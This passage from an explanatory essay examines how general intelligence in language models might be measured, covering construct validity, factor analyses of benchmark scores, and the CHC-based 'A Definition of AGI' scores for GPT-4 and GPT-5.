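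The researchers next build a benchmark for each task. They check that its questions are representative, that the questions were not in the models' training data, and that two independently built benchmarks for the same task agree. A model's reasoning score is a weighted average of its scores on the tasks. Finally, they test whether reasoning correlates with working memory and not with emotional intelligence across all the models on a leaderboard. If the results don't match the network, they revise the benchmarks or the network and try again.

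Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary investigator began with only seven subtests and some background notions of intellect. Freiesleben's order lets researchers notice when a benchmark leaves out part of reasoning, but it also commits them to a theory earlier.

The final check is hard to interpret because its result depends on which models are on the leaderboard. If the leaderboard mixes weak early models with strong later ones, the effect Krakauer warns of can make even unrelated abilities correlate. Reasoning would then appear to be related to working memory, as the network predicts, but also to emotional intelligence, which contradicts the network.

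Freiesleben also treats a single model with very high reasoning and very low working memory as conflicting with the theory, but a positive correlation between the two abilities allows for exceptions.

He discusses Borsboom's objection that few if any theoretical terms in psychology have a distinctive enough place in a network to be identified by it. He replies that psychologists' networks may be too simple, because testing the same people on many constructs is difficult, whereas giving the same models more benchmarks is easy. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with these networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

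More benchmarks of the same kind would not fully answer Borsboom, though, because the rival explanations of *g* can all produce the same correlations. Experiments might distinguish between them. Cronbach and Meehl's networks can include the effects of interventions, for instance whether coaching that raises test scores also improves schoolwork. AI developers could similarly test whether extra training on benchmark questions also improves a model's performance on other tasks. The objection is strong against a network made only of correlations, but weaker if the network also includes predictions about what changes when researchers alter the system. Freiesleben accepts that correlations can't establish a cause, but he thinks agreement with the network would still partly justify calling what the models do reasoning.

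He also recognises that borrowing a network from human psychology might be a mistake, but he defends it because people who hear that a model reasons well will assume what they would assume about a person who reasons well. This seems a good reason to start with the human network, as long as researchers treat it as a hypothesis about AI systems. If reasoning and working memory were unrelated in models, users would need to know that. Changing the network to match would make the theory more accurate, but "reasoning" would no longer mean what users think it means.

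There is some evidence that test scores can fit a borrowed network of correlations and still be a poor guide to behaviour. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires designed for people. The scores correlated as theories about people predict, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism, for example. But when the researchers ranked the models by their behaviour on matching practical tasks, the order differed from the questionnaire ranking, and for sexism and racism it ran the opposite way. These questionnaires measured attitudes, so tests of ability might do better.

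### From a broad concept to a score

Many things people want to measure in AI systems have no theory as developed as CHC. *Position* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) offers a procedure that doesn't depend on one, adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The procedure starts with a background concept, which is everything people understand by a term. Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the term to things they can observe. They then build an instrument, such as a set of questions with a scoring rule, and use it to obtain scores.

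Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept includes every group and every way of demeaning it. Researchers might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and to particular patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They could define the score of a text as the number of times these patterns occur, so a text that equates a group with an animal once and with a disease twice scores 3. The next step is to decide who will do the counting and to write their instructions.

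Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The paper on the mathematics benchmark MATH discusses problem-solving abilities, while the FrontierMath paper discusses AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Even people who agreed on one of these aims could disagree about whether to score correct answers, correct steps or the absence of needless steps. Some scores for mathematical reasoning correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

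In each round of the procedure, researchers define the concept before measuring it. Between rounds they can revise the definition, for example because the first version would cost too much to measure. Checking the instrument can also reveal a fault in the concept. A colleague might notice that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, and people with disabilities might object that it leaves out calling them "inspirational". The procedure is compatible with Chang's epistemic iteration, but it requires an explicit definition at the start, which the makers of the first thermoscopes didn't have.

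Errors are easier to find when instruments are based on the same definition. If two such instruments give different scores, at least one is faulty. When the definitions differ too, nobody can tell whether the difference in scores comes from the instruments or the definitions.

Wallach and colleagues also require the definition to say whether the concept causes the observations or the observations define it. Under this rule, researchers would have to define general intelligence either as a capacity that produces success on many tasks or as generality, the breadth of that success. The procedure works with either definition, so researchers can use it without believing in psychological *g*.

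### What benchmark makers do in practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how makers of language-model benchmarks define and defend what they measure. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model screened these, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then read the 522 and selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

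The experts found a definition of the target in 78.2 percent of the articles. They judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41 percent of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the articles, 53.4 percent, gave any evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues counted generously, sometimes accepting as evidence a benchmark maker's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2 percent of the articles compared their results with those from other benchmarks that measure something similar, and 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

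These percentages are approximate. For the 46 articles that two experts read, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether a definition counts as contested is also partly a matter of opinion. But the overall pattern would change only if the reviewers were wrong about a great many articles.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) concludes from the review that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. This conclusion seems too harsh on benchmarks with contested definitions, because Cronbach and Meehl expected definitions to be loose at first and to improve with research. It is fairer to benchmarks without evidence of validity, because none of the three accounts lets researchers assume that a test measures what they intended.

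A benchmark built from convenient tasks can mismeasure a construct even when its makers have defined the construct well. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers. To avoid such gaps, Bean and colleagues recommend defining the whole range of relevant tasks and sampling from it.

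### Broader claims need more assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka explain what researchers must assume to draw increasingly ambitious conclusions. Each row of this table adds conditions to those in the rows above it.

| Conclusion about a model | Conditions it adds |
| --- | --- |
| It will do equally well on new questions of the same kind | The test questions played no part in building the model; they are a random sample; there are enough of them |
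| It will do equally well on other benchmarks for the task | Results hold up with different data; they hold up with different scoring rules |
| It is this good at the task in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task; its data cover the whole range; its scoring rule reflects success |
| It has an underlying capability, such as reasoning | A plausible theory says what the capability is and how it relates to others; the questions sample the behaviour that the theory links to it |

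If each condition had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all three in the first row held would be 0.9³, or 73 percent. For all ten conditions in the table, it would be 35 percent. Real conditions are not independent, and Freiesleben and Zezulka say that weaker ones may sometimes be enough, but adding a condition can't raise the chance that they all hold.

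They use ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, to show how researchers can narrow a conclusion. The best programs' error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015. When other researchers used the original method to build a new test with new photographs, the programs did 11 to 14 percent worse but ranked in the same order. About a fifth of the original photographs also had more than one plausible label. ImageNet therefore supports conclusions about which program classifies images better, but not about how often a program will be wrong on other images.

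Interpreting a low score also requires assumptions. In 2017, a competition tested 160 models on predicting how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, using 15 years of survey data. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades. Better data might have allowed better predictions, because the survey covered only about 4,200 families and missed relevant facts, such as one girl's strong support from people outside her immediate family. The low score therefore does not show that teenagers' grades are unpredictable. Similarly, a benchmark that every current model fails does not show that the task is beyond AI.

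The last row of the table matters most for general intelligence. Even on Kane's account, which starts from conclusions rather than constructs, researchers need a theory once they claim that a model has an underlying capability. Freiesleben and Zezulka reject the idea that benchmarks can provide a "theory-free science", because benchmark scores support substantial conclusions only when researchers add assumptions.

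Reynolds explains the difficulty with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. It is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Until that date, every observation fits both descriptions, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined later. In the same way, a model that passes a legal benchmark may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at questions that come with all the relevant texts. More questions of the same kind won't show which. Reynolds uses Goodman's term "projectibility" for whether a step from observed to unobserved cases is justified.

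A broad claim usually takes several such steps, and Reynolds points out that researchers can justify each one separately without justifying the whole chain. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of a benchmark's legal questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in an application's drafts. The application could still overlook a controlling court decision in a fifth of its memos, because the benchmark didn't require searching and the lawyers checked only the citations in the drafts.

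A chain can fail even when the studies fit together properly. Suppose systems H and L each draft 100 memos, and H does better on the benchmark. H's drafts contain 20 errors and L's contain 80. Reviewers catch 90 of the 100 errors. If they caught the same share of each system's errors, 2 would remain in H's memos and 8 in L's. But H's errors are subtler, and reviewers catch only 14 of them, compared with 76 of L's, which leaves 6 errors in H's memos and 4 in L's. The benchmark correctly predicted which system would write better drafts, and the 90 percent figure is also correct, but combining them gives the wrong prediction of which system's reviewed memos will have fewer errors.

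Reynolds applies this to tests of AGI. Passing tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning could mean that a system has general capability, or that it does well on short tasks that have a familiar format and don't involve other people. Adding a fifth subject in the same format would not show which explanation is right. Testers would learn more by keeping the subject the same and changing the format, task length or available tools.

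Some users don't need to measure a construct. A law firm could have an application write memos in response to the firm's own requests, then count the errors that remain after its lawyers review them. In Reynolds's hypothetical results, 1 of 200 memos about termination clauses still had a serious defect, compared with 18 of 200 about notice periods, although both topics belong to employment law. The firm could reasonably use the application for termination clauses without deciding whether the application can do legal reasoning, but the firm could not cite those memos as evidence of general intelligence.

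## The general factor in the scores of language models

Comparing AI systems on general intelligence requires a construct, and some psychologists think they already have one. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) propose applying *g* to machines. They define artificial general intelligence as a construct that represents the shared variance in AI systems' performance. It shows up as a positive manifold, meaning positive correlations between the systems' scores on diverse tasks, including spatial as well as verbal ones.

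Most definitions of AGI set a level of ability, usually a human one. Gignac and Szodorai object that psychologists find a general factor among people of low ability as well as high, and that researchers have also found one in dogs, deer and orangutans. They therefore expect AGI to appear across almost the whole range of AI systems. They also object to definitions of AGI as the ability to learn and act in many environments, arguing that these simply describe intelligence and don't distinguish AGI from AI.

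One merit of the proposal is that anyone with a table of scores can test it. If arithmetic and reading scores did not correlate across AI systems, there would be no AGI in this sense. But the proposal would also, oddly, count very weak systems as a clear case of AGI. The four invented systems that scored at most 8 out of 100 on arithmetic, reading and maps would qualify, because the correlations between their scores were above 0.97. Gignac and Szodorai could accept this, since finding a general factor in dogs does not show that dogs are highly intelligent either. They would then be answering a different question from the one people argued about in September 2026, which was whether AGI had arrived.

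Correlations across a population of models cannot show whether a particular system is generally intelligent. A single system can have a factor score, but this only gives its position relative to the others in the sample. The average factor score is zero, whichever models are included. If a thousand weak models were added to a leaderboard, the factor scores of all the good ones would rise. If only strong models remained and they got nearly everything right, there would be almost no variance left to share, and AGI defined by the general factor would disappear because the systems had become too good.

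Researchers can look for something general within one individual by testing that person repeatedly. Gignac and Szodorai describe an experiment in which 101 people took nine tests of memory and speed on 100 occasions. When people did unusually well on one test, they tended to do well on others that day, though these correlations were weaker than the ones between people. Almost all the evidence on language models comes from comparing different models, just as most research on *g* compares different people.

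### One factor, three factors or eight

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models from the GPT-3 period on 27 language tasks from HELM, a public benchmark collection. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors together accounted for 82 percent of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). They concluded that the models' capabilities are "not monolithic".

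The three factors fitted the data poorly, as one would expect with so few models. They correlated with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. Factors that correlate positively may have a general factor above them, as the broad abilities do in CHC theory. If these three do, the square of comprehension's loading on the general factor is 0.51 × 0.43 / 0.22, or about 1.00, so the general factor would be practically identical to comprehension. This calculation is unreliable because the correlation of 0.22 could plausibly be anything from −0.14 to 0.53.

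Better evidence for separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Models with this training tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). If the training caused both differences, then one ability can improve while the other gets worse.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a far larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests, three for each of four abilities in CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73,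 compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

The median model solved fewer than 9 percent of the problems on GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren. A strong positive manifold therefore existed in a population in which most models could hardly do school arithmetic, which makes the invented example plausible.

Ilić and Gignac had planned to fit a hierarchy with the four abilities in the middle and a general factor on top. This failed because the statistical model gave two of the four abilities negative variances, which is impossible. The correlations suggest that the problem lay in how they had grouped the tests. They had classed HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a story, as fluid reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests but at 0.95 with Winogrande, which they had classed as reading. Burnell's team had classed HellaSwag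 as domain knowledge. People who classify benchmarks by reading the questions may easily disagree, and the correlations between models' scores need not match anyone's classification.

Models with one factor and with two factors also fitted badly. Ilić and Gignac settled on a model in which every test depends on a general factor, and the tests of reading and knowledge also share a second factor that is independent of the first. They let three pairs of very similar tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. This model fitted acceptably, and its general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance. But they chose it after looking at the data, and in that situation Cronbach and Meehl wanted a test on fresh data. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 language models gave very similar results, but they came from the same download.

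The battery was also narrow. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and three of those drew on the same pool of elementary mathematics questions. None of the tests was spatial, which is one reason Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than AGI. They note that even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so the use of verbal tests does not fully explain the high correlations among the models' scores. The length of the tests explains a little more, because chance errors average out over hundreds of questions. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63.

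Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a similar result with different benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, they analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. They found one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They treat this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

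*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), by contrast, reports eight separate skills, including general language understanding and truthfulness. This need not contradict the others, because the number of factors depends partly on how the researcher draws the axes. Take again the four tests that need a mixture of two unrelated abilities, *h* and *i*. Two statisticians could describe them like this:

| | Loading on *h* | Loading on *i* | Loading on a general factor | Loading on a contrast |
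| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.778 | 0.354 |
| Tests 3 and 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.778 | −0.354 |

The correlation between tests 1 and 2 is 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73 using the first two columns and 0.778² + 0.354² = 0.73 using the last two. Tests 1 and 3 correlate at 0.48 on both descriptions. One statistician reports two separate skills, the other reports a strong general factor, and no further analysis of these scores could show that either is wrong. *From Benchmarks to Skills* used varimax, which selects axes like the first pair, on which each test depends mostly on one skill. Varimax will therefore seldom show a general factor, even if the tests all correlate.

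### When two generations make a factor

The positive correlations depend on which models take the tests, but not on the axes. Suppose two generations with equally many models take two tests. Within each generation, scores on the two tests are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1 on each test. The newer generation's average is *d* higher on both tests.

Every model's score is then its generation's average, which lies *d*/2 above or below the overall average, plus its own variation. The generations add *d*²/4 to the variance of each test, which becomes 1 + *d*²/4. They also produce a covariance of *d*²/4 between the tests, which had none before. The pooled correlation is

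r = (*d*²/4) / (1 + *d*²/4) = *d*² / (4 + *d*²)

If the generations differ by 2 standard deviations, r is 4/8 = 0.5, about the same as for human ability tests. If they differ by 4, r is 16/20 = 0.8, which is higher than the average that Ilić and Gignac found. But in either case, once a model's generation was known, its score on one test would not help predict its score on the other.

The pooled correlation is real, since the newer models are better at both mathematics and reading. But it does not show that a single ability improved, because developers might have separately found better ways to teach each subject.

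The same formula works for any two groups. A leaderboard might have one weak and one strong parent model, and hundreds of slightly retrained copies of each. If the parents differ by 10 times the standard deviation among the copies, the correlation between two tests is 100/104, or 0.96. If the parent with the better score on one test has the worse score on the other, the correlation is −0.96. Either way, the hundreds of entries contain hardly more information about how the two tests are related than two models would.

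To remove such copies, Ilić and Gignac compared the models' names and their numbers of parameters, the values adjusted during training. This method would miss copies with very different names. The median model in their sample had 7.24 billion parameters, about the same as Mistral 7B, which many people use as a base for their own models. Many of the 591 models may therefore have been built from the same one. The three samples gave similar results, which suggests that removing more of the obvious copies would change little, but models related in less obvious ways could still affect the results.

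Training aimed at benchmarks can raise or lower the correlation between tests. If half the developers practise on questions like those in two otherwise uncorrelated tests and gain 2 standard deviations on each, the tests will correlate at 0.5. If some developers concentrate on one test and the rest on the other, the correlation will fall. Krakauer points out that psychological testing has no such feedback, because people are not redesigned between tests.

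He also suggests that models' scores may correlate because the models all learn from much the same internet text. Shared text alone cannot explain why some models score higher than others, but models also differ in how much text they have learned from and how well. Since internet text mixes history, mathematics and other subjects, a model that has learned more of it will usually have learned more of each subject.

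### Did the general factor rise and fall?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer tries to separate the effect of time from whatever else the models share. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, competition mathematics, programming, and graduate-level science. He used the first principal component, which accounted for 90 percent of the variance.

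Release dates alone accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance on each benchmark, so he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model lay above or below it. The first component then accounted for 77 percent of the remaining variance, and the average correlation was still 0.71. In the example with two generations, the same step would have removed the correlation completely. His result is the best evidence in the paper, and it shows that the general factor reflects more than progress over time. It does not show what else the factor reflects, because developers often release small and large models at about the same time, and the large ones are usually better at everything.

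His claim that the factor later declined depends on splitting the models into periods.

| Models | Benchmarks | Number of models | Share of first component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 4 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 4 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 5 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 5 | 7 | 77% |

The fall to 64 percent is striking, but it is the least informative result because it comes from only four models. If four models' scores on four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would still account for about 60 percent of the variance on average, because with so few models some weighted sum of the scores is bound to vary a lot. With eight models it would account for less than 50 percent. The 64 percent is therefore compatible with no general factor or with a fairly strong one in four unusual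 models. Krakauer says in an appendix that this group is too small to test.

He also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this group, and he takes values above 1 as a hint of a second factor. But the eigenvalues for four benchmarks must add up to 4, and the first factor's 64 percent share is 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for the rest. His eigenvalues for the other periods are larger than those in his appendix by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of models. Correcting for this reduces 1.88 to 1.41. With four models, at most three eigenvalues can differ from zero, and their average is 1.33, so a second eigenvalue of this size is not unusual. In his appendix, he confirms a first factor in every sample he tests but does not confirm a second factor in any of them.

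The drop from 92 to 77 percent on five benchmarks is more credible, since each group has seven models. Krakauer attributes it to developers specialising in different areas, such as code or long chains of reasoning. He argues that time cannot explain it, because the models within each period came out only months apart. However, the first period lasted 13 months and the second only six. Scores on competition mathematics were rising by about 34 points a year, so the generation effect is probably larger in the earlier group.

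The models' average score also rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods, which left less room for the models to differ. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part with a variance of 4 and an unrelated part with a variance of 1, so that two tests correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. If the standard deviation of the general part halves, its variance falls to 1 and the correlation falls to 1/2, even though the abilities are connected in the same way as before. The decline may well be real, but these data can't distinguish it from the effects of a shorter period and a narrower range of scores.

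Krakauer also concludes that models trade one ability off against another, such as knowledge against programming, but his evidence for this is largely an artifact of arithmetic. After he subtracted the first component, the 10 remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and 7 of them were negative. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it amounts to subtracting each model's average score. Deviations from an average add up to zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero must have an average correlation of −1/4, whether or not any model makes a trade-off. The exceptions are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, so each pair probably shares something besides the general factor.

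He calls a rotation of the general factor his most consequential result. The first component turned by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 entered the sample, far more than at other steps. The cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the old and new weights would rank the models almost identically.

### Size and the general factor

If large models are better at nearly everything, the general factor might mostly reflect size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their factor and the number of parameters. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. They also cite an experiment in which Google researchers trained PaLM 2 at four sizes and found that performance on 27 benchmarks generally improved with size, though not evenly. Experiments like this come closest to studying one individual under different conditions, and they suggest that size is one cause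 of the positive correlations.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that a general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. The thesis compares psychologists' factor models, which ignore a language model's size, with computer scientists' scaling laws, which predict performance from size, training data or computing power. One version of these laws, by Ruan and colleagues, condenses a model's benchmark scores into a few principal components and uses them to predict its performance on other tasks. Unlike factors, principal components do not allow for errors specific to one test.

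Kearns combined the two approaches in a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. He used the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles about logic, language and everyday knowledge. The average correlation between the parts was 0.64. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the factors explained. In the combined model this factor was gone, and the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent.

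Kearns takes this to mean that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by ignoring size. However, the combined model also transforms the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve they follow as language models grow. Kearns also fitted a model with this transformation but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent. So the transformation alone was enough to break up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference to how the factors split.

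Directly removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 and the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. Across the 19 tests, one component still accounted for about 49 percent of the variance, which is well within the range usually found in human test scores.

Kearns also tested how well each method could predict scores on a part of the benchmark that the method had not used, fitting it to the lowest-scoring 80 percent of models and predicting the scores of the rest.

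| Method | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Number of parameters only | 3.56 |
| Principal components of the other scores | 1.47 |
| Factors, with size taken into account | 1.16 |

The difference between the last two methods was not statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it came from a single part, a puzzle about the order of events. But both did far better than using the number of parameters alone. A model's other scores therefore contain a lot of information about its performance that its parameter count does not, which is evidence against the idea that the general factor is only a proxy for parameter count. Some of that information may reflect other aspects of scale, such as how much text the model was trained on.

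The factor would still be real even if model size explained all of it. Supporters of *g* have long proposed brain size as one of its causes, and they would welcome a strong link. Size would make the factor misleading for researchers who wanted to know which of two equally large models is better designed. They should remove the effect of size, as Spearman did with age, but someone choosing a model to use has no reason to do so.

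### Ability or achievement

Another reason Ilić and Gignac did not call their factor intelligence is that they could not tell whether it measured ability or only achievement. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal, and achievement as how much of that capacity someone has realised in a particular field through instruction or practice. A law graduate who passes the bar exam after studying for it has shown achievement.

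They illustrate the difference with two college students who practised repeating strings of digits. Most adults can manage about seven. After some 250 hours of practice, one student could repeat 68 digits and the other 82. In a later study by other researchers, training people on digits did not even improve their memory for letters. A very high score can therefore come from practice and be weak evidence of any wider ability. Gignac and Szodorai argue that AI systems often train on the kind of content that the tests contain, so the evidence so far supports "artificial achievement" more than artificial intelligence.

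*From Benchmarks to Skills* offers some support for this. For seven of its eight skills, extra parameters added little, and high scores mostly reflected how well a model's training data and design matched the skill. For example, models trained intensively on short classification questions did well on the skill that relies on such questions.

A general factor in the scores of language models is not enough to show that they differ in general ability, because Kaufman found a general factor in school achievement tests too. Among language models, an achievement factor would arise if some had learned more than others from text that covers every subject. Its loadings could be identical to those of an ability factor. Thomson's theory fits this case rather well, with facts and procedures learned from text as the small elements that the tests sample.

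A set of tests that are new to the models could separate the two. After IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed having experts on human intelligence write a unique battery for computers. In the easier version of his challenge, programmers could supply data and algorithms after the fact. In the harder one, the computer would have to organise the information for itself, and only success in that version would count as intelligence for him. Ilić and Gignac think that language models may have met the harder standard to some extent, because developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. That seems generous, since developers may do so anyway, and a model can practise a type of question without seeing the exact ones in the test.

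Haznitrama and colleagues tried something similar with ten models. They adapted three old psychological tests: Raven's matrices, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. A program generated the text versions of the matrices, so those questions were new, but their format was familiar. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 ordinary benchmarks, which suggests that whatever the benchmarks measure extends to less familiar tasks. With only ten models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. They also used a plain average of the benchmark scores instead of scores on the factor they had extracted from 156 models, so they did not directly test how the new tests relate to that factor.

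The picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the ordinary benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract visual puzzles. Only six models had scores on both Raven's and ARC-AGI 2, however. In people, matrices are a standard test of fluid reasoning and a good indicator of *g*. If the low correlation held up in a larger sample, the general factor in language models would leave out something close to the centre of the human one.

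But the picture version may measure visual perception as much as reasoning. Some models described shapes that were not there, and models did better with text than with pictures on all three tests. People did better with pictures on the matrices, solving about 44 percent of the text versions and 81 percent of the picture puzzles. The same test apparently makes different demands on humans and machines, so it lacks measurement invariance, and a model's low score cannot be interpreted the way a person's could. To find out whether the general factor is an ability, researchers would need new tests whose format handicaps no model, and enough models to check whether the factor from the old benchmarks predicts which models do well on the new tests.

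## Definitions of AGI taken from theories of human cognition

A general factor describes a population of models, so it can't show whether any one of them is generally intelligent. Psychology also offers a list of human abilities, and a tester can check how many of them a particular system has. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this with CHC theory, the three-level hierarchy of human abilities. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the prominent language-model critic Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, who helped develop CHC theory. They count an AI as an AGI if its "cognitive versatility and proficiency" are at least those of a well-educated adult. Basil Halperin used the same standard when he denied in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

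To make its definition measurable, "A Definition of AGI" divides cognition into ten components worth 10 percent each. A system that earns all the points counts as an AGI. The paper was published in October 2025 with scores for two OpenAI models and revised that December.

| Component | One of its tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
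| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts on other questions | 4 | 4 |
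| Visual processing | Judge whether a video is physically possible | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage within 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Both models are now old, but Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two on the definition's website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used their scores in November. The 57 percent score is for a model from August 2025 and gives little idea of how the systems of late 2026 would do.

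In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott examined the points GPT-5 had lost. They thought ordinary engineering would recover nearly all of them, but that long-term storage would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, put the chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent at 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

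### What comes from CHC theory and what does not

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from CHC theory but edited it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists 16 broad abilities in McGrew's version of the theory. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out the five that concern smell, touch and bodily movement. It also combines two kinds of knowledge into one component and two kinds of speed into another, and splits long-term storage and retrieval, a single ability in McGrew's list, into two components, for a total of ten.

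These edits affect the total. GPT-5 has no body, so it would presumably have scored zero on the five missing abilities, making its total 57 out of 150, or 38 percent. If storage and retrieval had been a single component, scored as the average of the two, GPT-5 would have received 2 on it and 55 out of 90 overall, or 61 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. That aim is sensible, but they kept vision, hearing and the speed of moving a mouse pointer.

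The AGI score does not use *g*, even though *g* sits at the top of the theory. It compares a system with fixed standards and counts every component equally, so a researcher can calculate it for one system without testing any others. The score would not change even if all the rival explanations of *g* turned out to be wrong.

The authors chose the equal weights, as they acknowledge. Doubling the weight of long-term storage would lower GPT-5's total to 52 percent, and doubling the weights of knowledge, reading and mathematics instead would raise it to 66 percent. The weights within the components are also judgements. For example, planning is worth 1 percent of the total, the same as popular culture.

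To earn the two points for common sense, a system must score above 85 percent on PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical situations, and above 80 percent on a benchmark of everyday moral judgements. It gets no partial credit, so a system with 84 percent on the first and 95 percent on the second earns nothing. Thresholds like these help explain how GPT-4 could score zero for reasoning. A system that scores zero has fallen below the standard but may still have some of the ability.

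CHC theory also sets no threshold for general intelligence. It describes differences among people, and someone with low scores on every broad ability still has a CHC profile. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore had to choose their own rule, that 100 percent signifies AGI, and it is demanding. A system can earn the six points for science, social science and history by getting the top mark in two Advanced Placement exams in each area. American students take these exams for university credit, and often about a fifth of test-takers get the top mark. Few well-educated adults could do so in six subjects and also solve competition geometry problems. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100 percent represents someone highly proficient in everything they test, which is a higher standard than their one-sentence definition suggests.

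### Adding up the components

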